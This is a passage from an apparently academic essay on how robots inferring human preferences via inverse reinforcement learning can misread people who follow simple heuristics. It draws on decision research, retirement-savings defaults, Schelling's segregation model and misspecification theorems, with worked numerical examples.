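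Şimşek and Buckmann also found only small differences in a larger comparison on 63 datasets. When the methods learned from half the objects, logistic regression was right 74.7 percent of the time, take-the-best 74.3 percent, the best single cue 73.4 percent and tallying 72.5 percent. Tallying was generally the most accurate when there were very few examples. So simple rules are often about as accurate as complex ones, and more accurate mainly when data are scarce.

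In investing, data are nearly always scarce compared with the noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison between 14 optimizing models and the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the N funds available. The models had ten years of stock data, while 1/N used none. Across seven investment problems, 1/N ranked first of the 15 strategies on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and no optimizing model consistently beat it.

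### Do people stop at one good reason?

A rule can predict people's choices well without people using it. Arndt Bröder tested take-the-best in 2000 with a game in which participants played stockbrokers and paid for each cue they saw. About 65 percent of them made choices that fitted take-the-best when information was expensive, but only about 15 percent did when it was cheap or free. Even the higher figure came from a design that favored the rule, since Bröder told participants how valid each cue was and made them buy the cues in order of validity.

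Newell and Shanks let participants buy the cues in any order. They counted a purchase as unnecessary if the participant had already found a cue that favored one share, because take-the-best stops there. In their first experiment, 16 participants made unnecessary purchases on 15 percent of trials when a cue cost a fifth of the reward for a correct prediction, and on 64 percent when it cost a tenth. Only one participant followed take-the-best throughout, except for swapping the order of two cues with almost equal validities.

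Two further experiments made take-the-best easier to follow. When Newell and Shanks told 12 new participants how the cues ranked, most bought them in the right order, but they still bought unnecessary information on 44 percent of trials. Some complained that a share with every cue in its favor could still lose. In the last experiment, the better-supported share always won. Of 24 participants, 16 searched in the right order, and 12 of those rarely bought more than they needed, although one of the 12 usually guessed without buying anything. Buying extra information reduced the others' earnings. Across these two experiments, people who followed take-the-best earned an average of £3.11, while the rest earned £1.92 with nearly the same accuracy.

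How the information was presented also mattered. The last experiment included eight pairs in which take-the-best gives the wrong answer. When participants had to buy cues one at a time, 11 of the 24 got all eight wrong, as the rule predicts. When they saw the same pairs on paper with every cue visible, only two did.

Gigerenzer and Brighton object that participants in the first experiment had only 60 trials to learn that one cue was right 70 percent of the time and another 69 percent, when learning this would have taken at least 100 trials. They also think it unfair to reject take-the-best because some people deviate from it, without showing that another model predicts those people better. Bergert and Nosofsky ran such a comparison in 2007, allowing for occasional errors, and concluded that the great majority of their participants used take-the-best rather than weighing and adding the cues.

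Researchers disagree similarly about the recognition heuristic. Richter and Späth taught German participants that some American cities they had heard of had no international airport, which suggested that those cities were small. On average, participants still chose the familiar city over an unfamiliar one 82 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent or more without the conflicting fact. Richter and Späth took the drop as evidence that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at individuals and found that a majority, 17 people, chose the familiar city at least 31 times out of 32. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes that reanalysis and the broader claim that most people rely on such heuristics. In a later experiment with conditions chosen to suit the recognition heuristic, additional knowledge affected the decisions of half the participants.

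Many people seem to use these rules some of the time, and the price of information seems to make a large difference. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews evidence that this effect isn't just reluctance to spend. Bröder and colleagues kept the price of a cue the same and changed how much participants could gain by buying more cues. Across 11 conditions, the share of people using take-the-best rose with its relative payoff, with a correlation of 0.83.

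Distraction can make people use take-the-best less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they used it to save effort. When Bröder and Schiffer had participants count the nines in a stream of digits while playing the stock game, the share using take-the-best fell from 60 to 26 percent. Bröder and Newell suggest that combining a few visible cues is easy, and that the hard part is working out that one cue would be enough. When participants had to recall the cues from memory, take-the-best was more common, and distraction made it more common still.

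These findings support opposite predictions for someone putting away groceries, who can see the open shelf but has to remember what is in the drawers. Habit may matter more in a home than what the person can see or has to remember. Participants who had settled on a strategy in the stock game mostly kept it after the payoffs changed, even when the experimenters hinted at the change. Someone who moves house could likewise keep arranging the new kitchen by a rule that suited the old one.

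### The dispute over gambles

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig extended one-reason decisions to gambles in 2006 with the priority heuristic. For gambles with no losses, a person first compares the worst outcomes and chooses the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible gain. Otherwise, they compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes and, if those differ by at least ten percentage points, choose the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely. If neither difference is large enough, they choose the gamble with the larger maximum gain.

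Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that the priority heuristic implies several well-known violations of expected utility theory without any adjustable parameters, whereas its main rival, cumulative prospect theory, has five. In *The beauty of simple models*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2011) see having no adjustable parameters as a general advantage, because researchers can find out precisely how well such models predict and where they fail. Michael Birnbaum has identified choices that the priority heuristic fails to predict.

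*One-reason decision making in risky choice?* (Hilbig, 2008) points out that the choices the priority heuristic predicts often agree with the rest of the information, so they can't show that people ignored it. Suppose someone prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The heuristic predicts this choice because the worst outcomes differ by $40, which is more than a tenth of the largest possible gain, $100. But a risk-averse person who considered every outcome could easily make the same choice. Alice's path around the vase is ambiguous in the same way.

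### Under time pressure

Researchers can partly resolve this ambiguity by watching how people search for information. Rieskamp and Hoffrage found in 1999 that people choosing among four companies under high time pressure concentrated on the most valid cues and tended to compare all the companies on one cue before moving to the next. Take-the-best predicts this pattern, but so do elimination by aspects and other rules that go through the cues in order.

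Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception*, studied people hunting for treasure. In one task, participants had limited time to classify objects from their features. Chen and colleagues used the participants' choices to derive heuristics that rely on fewer features when time is short. These heuristics classified objects better than strategies that used every feature. In another task, people walked through a virtual room, sometimes in thick fog. Robots using the strategies people used in fog did well in conditions where standard planning methods often failed to finish the search. But when the difficulty was the cost of information, an optimizing planner did better than the human strategies.

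### Can a toolbox explain anything?

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call the collection of heuristics an adaptive toolbox. One objection is that a large enough toolbox could explain any behavior. If a participant keeps buying cues after take-the-best would have stopped, a defender can say that they were tallying or, if tallying doesn't fit either, that they used a rule nobody has described yet. Newell and Shanks add that the environment is supposed to determine which heuristic a person uses, yet their participants behaved very differently in the same environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that such variety is expected when several rules do about equally well.

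People might use a single adjustable mechanism rather than a toolbox of separate heuristics. In evidence accumulation models, a person gathers cues until the evidence for one option passes a threshold. Someone with a low threshold stops at the first useful cue, as in take-the-best, while someone with a high threshold looks at every cue. Bröder and Newell conclude that existing data cannot show which account is right, because switching heuristics and changing the threshold can produce the same behavior.

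Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers answered the objection about flexibility in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (2013), showing that Bayesian model comparison can penalize a toolbox for each unnecessary tool. As a simplified example, suppose that take-the-best and tallying make opposite predictions about ten choices, that people using either rule make an error one time in ten, and that someone's choices match take-the-best on nine of the ten. The probability of that exact sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.039 under take-the-best alone. Under a toolbox that gives each rule a prior probability of one half, it is only 0.019, because half the prior probability is on tallying, which predicts the sequence very badly. With ten equally likely tools, nine of them no better than tallying, it would be about 0.004.

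An extra tool therefore has to improve the predictions enough to justify including it. If a second person agrees with tallying on nine of the ten choices, the probability of their sequence is about one in a billion under take-the-best alone but 0.019 under the two-rule toolbox, so the toolbox now explains the choices far better. This comparison is a good reply to the claim that no one can test a toolbox. But it works only if researchers have specified the toolbox's contents, and it doesn't help if they can add a rule after seeing the data without accounting for the other rules they might have added.

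### From choosing to arranging

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people choosing between options that an experimenter has described. Bröder and Newell note that their own experiments used at most three options and six cues, and that almost all the cues were yes-or-no. Most of the experiments also tested inferences with a right answer, such as which share will do better, rather than preferences. But Gigerenzer and Brighton cite an early review of studies of preferences, such as choices between apartments or jobs. It found clear evidence that people use rules that involve no trade-offs. It found evidence of people weighing and adding attributes only in choices with few options and attributes.

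Arranging a home differs from these tasks. Each action changes what the person can do next, since a pan in one cupboard leaves less room for the plates. Nobody supplies a list of cues. Feedback is also poor, because an awkward cupboard may waste only a few seconds a day and the person never finds out how another arrangement would have worked. Bhui and colleagues call environments with incomplete or delayed feedback "wicked" and note that learning can fail in them. So we have less reason to expect people's household rules to fit their homes as well as take-the-best fits the German cities. Chen and colleagues' treasure hunt is closer to ordinary life, because people had to move around and decide where to look, but they were gathering information, not arranging things for later use.

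Unlike a robot that finds a room already arranged, the experimenters knew what participants were trying to achieve and recorded each step of their search. Newell and Shanks could call a purchase unnecessary because they knew the participant's goal. In their share game, take-the-best and a full weighing of all four cues lead to the same choice in 112 of the 120 pairs, so someone who saw only which shares a participant picked usually couldn't have told which strategy the participant had used.

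## What traces do heuristics leave in homes, savings accounts and cities?

An observer who walks into a kitchen or looks at a savings account also sees only the result. But researchers have sometimes watched people arrange things, or had enough records to work out which rule they followed.

### Kitchens, workshops and desks

In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh (1995) studied videos of people cooking, assembling and packing, along with everyday observations in shops and workshops. One cook making an elaborate salad sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and red peppers and laid each vegetable out in a tidy row. She then arranged the slices around the edge of an oval platter she had never used. She wanted an even pattern without running out of tomatoes halfway round. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so the rows let her see how much of each vegetable was left without counting.

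A robot that arrived just before the cook fetched the platter would find three neat rows, and RLSP might well infer that she likes rows. It would make a similar mistake about the boxes in a house whose owner is about to move. But in the cook's case, having RLSP consider more of her future plans would not be enough to fix the mistake, because a perfect planner making the same salad would have no reason to make rows.

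Kirsh's distinction between physical and informational changes to a workspace explains why. Slicing a tomato is a physical change that brings the salad closer to being finished. A purely informational change could be replaced by an imaginary oracle that instantly answers questions such as what to do next. The noisy optimizer in RLSP effectively has an oracle already, since the algorithm computes the value of each of its actions exactly. Laying out rows would take effort and give it no new information. Under this model, the rows can therefore only be due to chance or to the cook wanting them for their own sake.

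People place many objects in homes and workplaces to guide later behavior. Kirsh leaves a roll of film by the door to remind himself to have it developed. Some dieters keep certain foods in the pantry instead of the fridge to avoid seeing them and snacking. Engineers hang rags on hot pipes to warn themselves and others. An observer who saw the film and assumed that Kirsh behaves optimally might decide that he likes having it by the door, when he actually wants the photographs and knows that he forgets things. A robot that made the same mistake would annoy him by continuing to put film there after he had the photographs.

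Clutter can be deliberate too. The carpenters Kirsh describes tidy up periodically but leave out small scraps of wood, which they can use to protect a surface from a clamp or raise a piece while the lacquer dries. RLSP would treat these scraps like any other mess, so a robot using it to help could throw away wood the carpenter had chosen to keep.

For a 1983 study, Thomas Malone interviewed ten office workers about how they organized the papers on their desks. He distinguished files, which people label and put in order, from piles, which they don't. A pile saves its owner from having to decide where a document belongs, and a document left in view is a reminder to deal with it. Someone with piles may care a great deal about finding things and meeting deadlines but have trouble filing, so an observer who infers from the piles that the owner cares little about order could be wrong.

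It is less clear how well piles work. Malone's anecdotal evidence suggested that people are surprisingly good at finding documents in their offices. Kirsh contrasts this with a 1991 study by Mark Lansdale, in which people were bad at remembering where icons had been in an array. They complained most often that the locations were arbitrary, and further experiments showed that people did much better when a meaningful system determined the locations. A desk that looks random to everyone else may therefore be well organized for its owner.

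A simple rule can also produce a good arrangement. Suppose a pile contains two documents, and its owner needs the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. If she always returns the document she just used to the top, the one she needs next will be there 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A perfect planner who knew these probabilities would always keep the first document on top and be right 80 percent of the time. She has to look beneath the top document 12 more times in every 100 than the planner does, but she never has to work out how often she needs each one.

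Many arrangements also make sense without reference to memory or attention. Kirsh keeps his knives beside the cutting board, which helps him think only about cutting when he stands there, but also saves him a walk across the kitchen. A noisy optimizer would put them in the same place. Kirsh's evidence doesn't show how common purely informational arrangements are, because he collected examples, mostly from people expert at their tasks, and didn't count cases across ordinary homes. He also thinks nobody can meaningfully estimate how much computation such arrangements save.

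### Splitting the money evenly

Savings accounts leave a more exact record. Many American employees save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, which takes part of each paycheck and invests it in funds the employee picks from a menu. In 2001, Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler hypothesized that some savers divide their contributions evenly across the funds on the menu. This is the 1/N rule that did well against optimizing models of investment.

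In one of their experiments, University of California employees divided hypothetical contributions between two funds. Different groups saw different pairs, drawn from a stock fund, a bond fund and a balanced fund that was half stocks and half bonds.

| Funds on offer | Share in stocks if split evenly | Average share in stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks and bonds | 50% | 54% |
| Stocks and balanced | 75% | 73% |
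| Balanced and bonds | 25% | 35% |

Part of the difference comes from the menus, since nobody choosing between the balanced fund and the bond fund could put more than half their money in stocks. But a saver might split her money evenly whatever the menu. An observer who assumed she was optimizing would conclude from the second menu that she wants three quarters of her money in stocks, and from the third that she wants only a quarter. She may just want to avoid putting everything in the wrong fund, or to finish the form.

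Benartzi and Thaler also compared real retirement plans and found that employees put more of their money in stocks when a larger share of the funds offered were stock funds. They had only totals for whole plans, but Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, obtained individual records for more than 570,000 savers. The plans offered between 4 and 59 funds, but the typical saver used three or four regardless of how many were offered. Only about 0.5 percent put money in every fund available. In plans with more than ten funds, the share of funds that were stock funds did not correlate with the share of contributions that savers put into stocks.

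Many new savers still divided their money evenly among the funds they used. Of those with two funds, 64 percent put between 45 and 55 percent in each. Only 18 percent of those with three funds split their money almost equally, compared with 37 percent of those with four, perhaps because thirds are awkward to enter as percentages. About another 10 percent of those with three funds put half their money in one and a quarter in each of the others. Many people seem to pick a few funds and then divide their money in a way that makes the arithmetic easy.

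Huberman and Jiang point out that this could be rational, because a few funds can give a saver a suitable mix of risk and return. Their records are also a weaker test of the menu's influence than the experiment was, because few savers faced menus as lopsided as those in the table. For more than nine in ten savers, stock funds made up between 56 and 77 percent of the menu.

Savers' choice of funds probably reflects roughly what they want. About a third put all their contributions into stock funds, and 13 percent put nothing into them. So an observer can learn more from which funds a person picked than from the exact percentages, although a model that assumes savers optimize would treat the percentages as carefully chosen too.

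Older accounts raise another problem, because market returns change how the savings are divided. Suppose someone split her savings evenly between stocks and bonds and then left them alone. If the stocks have doubled in value and the bonds have grown by a fifth, she now has 62.5 percent in stocks without having decided to. Huberman and Jiang studied even splits among new savers partly for this reason. An observer who knew how the funds had performed could correct for their growth, much as RLSP can allow for a toy train that moves by itself.

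### Leaving the default alone

Sometimes an account's owner hasn't arranged it at all. Under automatic enrollment, new employees contribute to a 401(k) plan at a preset rate, and the money goes into a preset fund, unless they choose otherwise. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that introduced this for new employees in 1998. Participation was 86 percent among those hired afterwards and 49 percent among those hired in the year before. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both the default contribution of 3 percent of pay and the default low-risk money market fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked.

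The effect of a default on savings can last for years. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) found that half of the participants subject to automatic enrollment still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund after three years.

Two similar employees are hired a year apart, one before their employer introduces automatic enrollment in its retirement plan and one after. The first has no retirement account, and the second contributes 3 percent to a money market fund. An observer who assumed optimization would conclude that the first doesn't want to save and that the second wants to save a little, very safely. More likely, neither has got round to deciding. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports a survey in which 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little and 24 percent planned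 to save more, but only 3 percent did.

People may leave a default alone for several reasons. Madrian and Shea suggest that inertia plays a part and that some employees take the default as investment advice. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested explanations by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as adding 50 cents to every dollar they saved. Blumenstock and colleagues attribute the effect largely to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits.

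Later work found that automatic enrollment has a much smaller effect on savings in the long run. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 American retirement plans and a British survey. The difference was large after 12 months, but by 36 months the average increase in savings was modest. Employees who have to sign up themselves tend to catch up by raising their contributions over time.

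*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 118,000 employees hired in the year before or the year after nine companies introduced automatic enrollment in savings plans, automatic increases in contributions, or both. An estimate based on the first year of employment, which assumed that employees accepted automatic increases at the high rate found in earlier research, suggested that the policies raised savings by 2.6 percent of income. Accounting for later changes reduced the estimate to 0.6 percent. People often changed jobs, sometimes before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and they cashed out 42 percent of their balances when they left. Many also refused the automatic increases. In a larger group of 21 companies, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first one.

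A default that someone has kept for a month is therefore weak evidence of what they want, while one kept for several years is somewhat better evidence. Refusing an automatic increase is better evidence still, because the employee had to act. Even so, the old default may not suit them. Choukhmane can reproduce the observed patterns with a model in which people plan their savings over a lifetime and changing a contribution costs them about $250 in money and trouble. If that model is right, someone who keeps the default expects to gain less than about $250 by changing it. But if present bias keeps them at the default, they could be losing much more and putting off the change every month.

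Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, examined what this disagreement means for choosing a default. They considered the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been given. The model of behavior affected which default was best, how large its benefits were, and how far the analysis could determine what was good for savers. A robot financial adviser would have the same difficulty inferring what a saver wants from a single account.

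### A segregated city with tolerant residents

Nobody chooses the whole pattern of who lives where in a city, so an observer can be wrong about what residents want even when every one of them chooses sensibly. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling showed this with a simple model. Members of two groups live on a grid with some vacant squares, and each person has up to eight neighbors. Suppose everyone is content when at least a third of their neighbors belong to their own group. Anyone who isn't content follows a form of satisficing and moves to the nearest vacant square where they would be.

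If the two groups start out in a checkerboard pattern, a person away from the edges has four neighbors from each group. Everyone is content, so nobody moves. Suppose a few people then leave at random and others move in. If someone loses two neighbors from her own group and gains one from the other, only two of her seven neighbors, or 29 percent, are from her own group. That is below a third, so she moves. Her old neighbors from her own group now have one fewer neighbor like themselves, which may push one of them below a third as well. Her new neighbors from the other group are also slightly closer to leaving.

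One move can set off many others. In simulations, by the time everyone is content again, around 70 percent of the average person's neighbors typically belong to their own group. An observer who inferred residents' preferences from this pattern would conclude that they strongly prefer their own group, though they would have been content with half as many neighbors like themselves. The same observer might have concluded from the checkerboard that these people love variety.

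Replacing the simple rule with careful optimization by each resident would not help much. In 2007 Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed that segregation can emerge even when everyone likes an evenly mixed neighborhood best and moves to the best place available. Each move changes the neighborhood for other people, and nobody takes that into account. The observer mistakenly treats the city as if one person had arranged it, just as RLSP would treat a shared kitchen.

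In Schelling's model, mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but this doesn't establish that they caused it in any particular city. Discrimination by landlords and lenders, differences in income, and strong preferences can all produce a similar pattern. Some people also choose a neighborhood carefully, to be near relatives, a place of worship, or shops where people speak their language. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know who moved, when, and which other homes were available to them.

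### How well do people read traces?

People regularly infer things from what others leave behind, and psychologists have begun to study how. Michael Lopez-Brau, Joseph Kwon and Julian Jara-Ettinger published a series of experiments on this in 2022. In one, participants looked at a plan of a room with several doors, several things a person might have come for, and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. They judged which door the person had used and what the person was after. In another, they judged whether one person or two had been in the room.

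The researchers compared these judgments with a model that infers likely paths and goals from the crumbs, favoring efficient paths. The model's answers closely matched the participants', so people seem to read traces much as RLSP does. As with the snapshots that Chandra and colleagues studied, the match is better evidence of what observers assume than of how often they are right.

Observers can also recognize that someone placed an object to send a message. In a 2023 paper, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger studied obstacles that people could easily get past, like a chair in front of a doorway. Because such an obstacle hardly stops anyone, an observer has to find another reason for it. Participants in the United States and among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, inferred that whoever placed the object wanted others to keep out. A model of an efficient person trying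 to communicate predicted their judgments well. The same reasoning could explain the engineers' rag on the hot pipe, but RLSP cannot represent an arrangement meant to change what someone else believes.

People sometimes attribute a pattern to copying rather than efficient planning. Adena Schachner and colleagues asked adults whether the similarity between two designs meant that one designer had copied the other. Participants were more likely to infer copying when efficiency could not explain the similarity. If both designs were the best way to do the job, two designers could have arrived at them independently. By the same reasoning, a visitor might suspect that a kitchen's inconvenient layout was copied from the owner's parents.

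Real rooms provide a better test of accuracy. In 2002 Samuel Gosling and colleagues had observers look around people's offices and bedrooms and rate the personalities of the occupants, whom they had never met. The researchers compared these ratings with the occupants' ratings of themselves and with ratings by people who knew them. Observers judged openness to new experiences most accurately, and were also fairly accurate about how organized and responsible someone was. But a visitor can recognize a well-organized person without knowing whether she wants her pans where they are or has just never moved them.

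## How wrong do inferred goals come out if a rule-follower is taken for an optimizer?

Suppose Alice has several kitchen shelves, each with a near slot and a far slot, and keeps one jar on each shelf. She prefers either the near slot for every jar or the far slot for every jar. A jar is worth 1 to her in the slot she prefers and 0 in the other. A robot that initially considers the two preferences equally likely finds three jars, all in near slots.

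If the robot models Alice as a noisy optimizer with β = 2, it assumes that she puts a jar in the slot she prefers with probability e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.881, and in the other with probability 0.119. If she chose separately each time, the probability of three near jars is:

- 0.881³ = 0.683 if she prefers near
- 0.119³ = 0.0017 if she prefers far

The robot's belief that she prefers near is therefore 0.683 / (0.683 + 0.0017), or 99.8 percent.

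But perhaps Alice always takes the first slot she reaches, which on these shelves is the near one. The probability that all three jars end up in near slots is then 1, whichever slot she prefers, so the belief should stay at 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 percent.

A more cautious robot could give each human model half of its prior. The probability of three near jars is then an average over the two models:

- ½ × 0.683 + ½ × 1 = 0.842 if she prefers near
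- ½ × 0.0017 + ½ × 1 = 0.501 if she prefers far

This robot's belief is 0.842 / (0.842 + 0.501), or about 63 percent. More near jars soon make it less sure:

| Jars found, all near | Belief that she prefers near: noisy optimizer | Belief that she prefers near: half the prior on each model | Cautious robot's belief that she follows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.627 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.636 | 0.717 |
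| 3 | 0.998 | 0.627 | 0.745 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.605 | 0.790 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.562 | 0.877 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.519 | 0.962 |

A noisy optimizer who prefers the near slot still uses the far slot about one time in eight, so she would put ten jars in a row in near slots with a probability of only 0.28. Someone who follows the rule would do it every time. Each additional jar in a near slot is therefore evidence that Alice follows the rule, and if she does, we can't infer from her jars which slot she prefers.

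If Alice put one jar in the far slot after three in the near slot, the cautious robot would be 98 percent sure that she prefers near, even though she had just done the opposite. The rule as stated has no exceptions, so the robot would have to conclude that she isn't following it. If the robot allows that someone following the rule slips one time in 20, the far jar raises its belief that she prefers near only from 64 to 74 percent.

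The drift back to 50 percent also depends on fixing β at 2. If β were so high that a noisy optimizer almost never made a mistake, an Alice who prefers near would arrange the jars the same way under either model, and the cautious robot would stay at 67 percent. More jars on the same kind of shelf couldn't raise that figure, but a second kitchen where she reaches the slots in a different order might.

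### Random and systematic error

Random error shrinks as data accumulate. If Alice really is a noisy optimizer who prefers near slots, the chance that most of her jars are in far slots is about 4 percent with three jars and less than 0.1 percent with eleven. A robot that misreads her preference after three jars will probably correct its mistake as it sees more.

Now suppose she follows the first-slot rule and prefers far. After three jars, a robot that models her as a noisy optimizer assigns 99.8 percent probability to the wrong answer. The error is systematic, so more jars raise that probability. If half of the people who follow the rule prefer far, the robot will be wrong about half of them, with near certainty in each case.

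Log loss measures such overconfidence. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability an observer gave to the truth, so lower is better. A robot that ignored the jars and stayed at 50 percent would have a log loss of 0.69. The overconfident robot's average is 3.00, because it gave the truth a probability of only 0.0025 in half the cases.

Two mathematical results from 2026 separate the kinds of error explicitly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. Choosing well let it learn an equally useful reward function from up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods needed. They also consider a person who acts like a noisy optimizer with slightly different wants from her real ones. The robot's loss from using the inferred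 reward then has two parts:

loss ≲ (a part that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / number of demonstrations) + (the person's own loss from acting as she does)

The second part remains however many demonstrations the robot sees. That is tolerable if the person's way of acting is only slightly worse for her than the best alternative, since the robot will eventually do about as well as she does. But the result requires a single nearby reward function to explain her behavior in every environment. If Alice prefers far but takes the first slot, she doesn't meet this condition, because her behavior on these shelves fits the opposite preference.

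*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar breakdown of the error for a learner that sees only part of the environment and infers rewards from people's comparisons. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the statistical error but does not reduce the bias caused by a fixed error in the learner's beliefs about the parts it can't see.

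### Good predictions from the wrong goal

A robot with the wrong human model can still predict well, so it may not notice its error. In the jar example, the robot that wrongly thinks Alice prefers near gives each new near jar a probability of 0.88, and it is right about the next jar every time.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described a more general version of this problem in 2017. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts what she does on 99 of the 100 days. An observer who understands the goal but gets some detail of her plan slightly wrong could easily do worse. A learning algorithm judged only by how well it predicts behavior may therefore select the first explanation. The mistake would become visible once a shortcut to the goal appeared and she took it.

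Steinhardt and Evans also worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious job, such as writing a paper. Finishing late is slightly worse than finishing early, so a perfect optimizer would do the job on the first day or never. They ran IRL on a record in which she waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, the version that assumed noisy optimization assigned a very high probability to the finished paper being worth less to her than the trouble of writing it. When she wrote it, the estimate went back to about where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only if her choices were very noisy.

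Steinhardt and Evans compared this with a version that allowed for present bias, in the form of hyperbolic discounting. The second version had no additional data about her, only a wider choice of human models, but it never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

### Which mistakes can a method tolerate?

Every human model is wrong to some extent. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out mathematically which errors matter for the standard models. They imagined a learner with unlimited data, which show exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. The learner then finds a reward function that would lead to this behavior if its human model were right.

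They judged the inferred reward function by two standards. The weaker one requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Human model | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer | none | none |
| Noisy optimizer | any, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | only a wrong β |

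The condition for the weaker standard allows many random mistakes. With two slots, Alice could use the wrong one 49 percent of the time, for any reason, and a robot with enough data would still learn which one she prefers. Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could also handle a person who never takes some actions.

A heuristic can break the condition by making an inferior action the most common one. The first-slot rule does this whenever Alice prefers the far slot. So does a rule of picking two apples and then sitting down to read, if she would have enjoyed a third. It therefore matters less how often someone fails to optimize than whether they make the same mistake each time.

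The noisy optimizer in these theorems chooses noisily now but values each action as if she will act perfectly afterwards. RLSP is closer to a third standard model, maximum causal entropy, in which the person takes her own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate found that model less tolerant than the noisy optimizer but more tolerant than the perfect optimizer. The two noisy models are the same for a single choice between two slots.

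The theorem's tolerance for a wrong β is consistent with the vase example, where changing β changed the robot's belief considerably, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and that robot had seen only one crossing. Villin and colleagues allow for a lasting loss when β is wrong. Their upper bound on this loss grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so doubling the mismatch quadruples the bound. They measure how much reward the person loses, which depends on the strength of her preferences as well as their order.

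### How much damage can a small error do?

None of the standard models is robust to an error in the dynamics of the environment or in the discount rate γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Skalse and Abate's first paper showed only that the inferred reward function might not be equivalent to the true one, and they expected a small error to make only a small difference. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They proved that, however small the error in γ or the dynamics, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed.

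The reason is that some rewards cancel out and leave no trace in behavior. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and add this to the reward for each step:

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole path, every state's number Φ is added once and subtracted once, except the starting state's, which is all that's left. Alice can't change where she started, so the addition doesn't affect what she does. Suppose she discounts at 0.95 a step and the robot assumes 0.96. The robot can't rule out an addition that cancels at 0.96, but at Alice's real rate it doesn't quite cancel, and leaves 0.01 × Φ for each state she enters. If Φ is 1,000 wherever she stands on a carpet, the inferred reward function contains a bonus of 10 for every step onto a carpet, even though nothing in her behavior suggested that she likes carpets.

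This proof concerns what a method can guarantee, not what usually happens. An algorithm with a prior that favors small weights would be unlikely to choose a reward function with such a large addition. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one isn't excluded. RLSP's short list of features is such a restriction, but it may leave out something Alice cares about.

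Their other main result covers small changes in behavior. If Alice is a noisy optimizer with β = 2 and values the near slot 0.01 more than the far one, she uses it 50.5 percent of the time. If she values it 0.01 less, she uses it 49.5 percent of the time. The policies are almost identical but the preferences are opposite, so a slight error in the human model could reverse the inferred preference. That alone would hardly matter to Alice, but a robot that then maximized the inferred reward would put every jar in the wrong slot.

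Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they also begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, for any dataset there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the human model predicts but wants very different things from those inferred. They construct this person by changing the probabilities of the actions in the dataset and almost nothing else. They consider this case too contrived to be likely in practice.

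They then proved that the error stays under control if the probabilities of actions respond to the person's wants in a regular way:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the person's behavior and the human model

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constant c, which must be positive, measures how sharply the logarithm of an action's probability curves as the reward weights change. Hong and colleagues illustrate this condition with someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

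The first-slot rule fails it as well. Alice's choice has probability 1 whatever she wants, so there is no curvature, c is zero and the bound is useless. Other heuristics could fail because they involve thresholds. A satisficer, for example, makes the same choice over a wide range of wants and then changes abruptly. The theorem is reassuring when people's behavior shifts gradually with their goals, but many of the rules that psychologists have described don't produce gradual shifts.

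### Tests with simulated and real people

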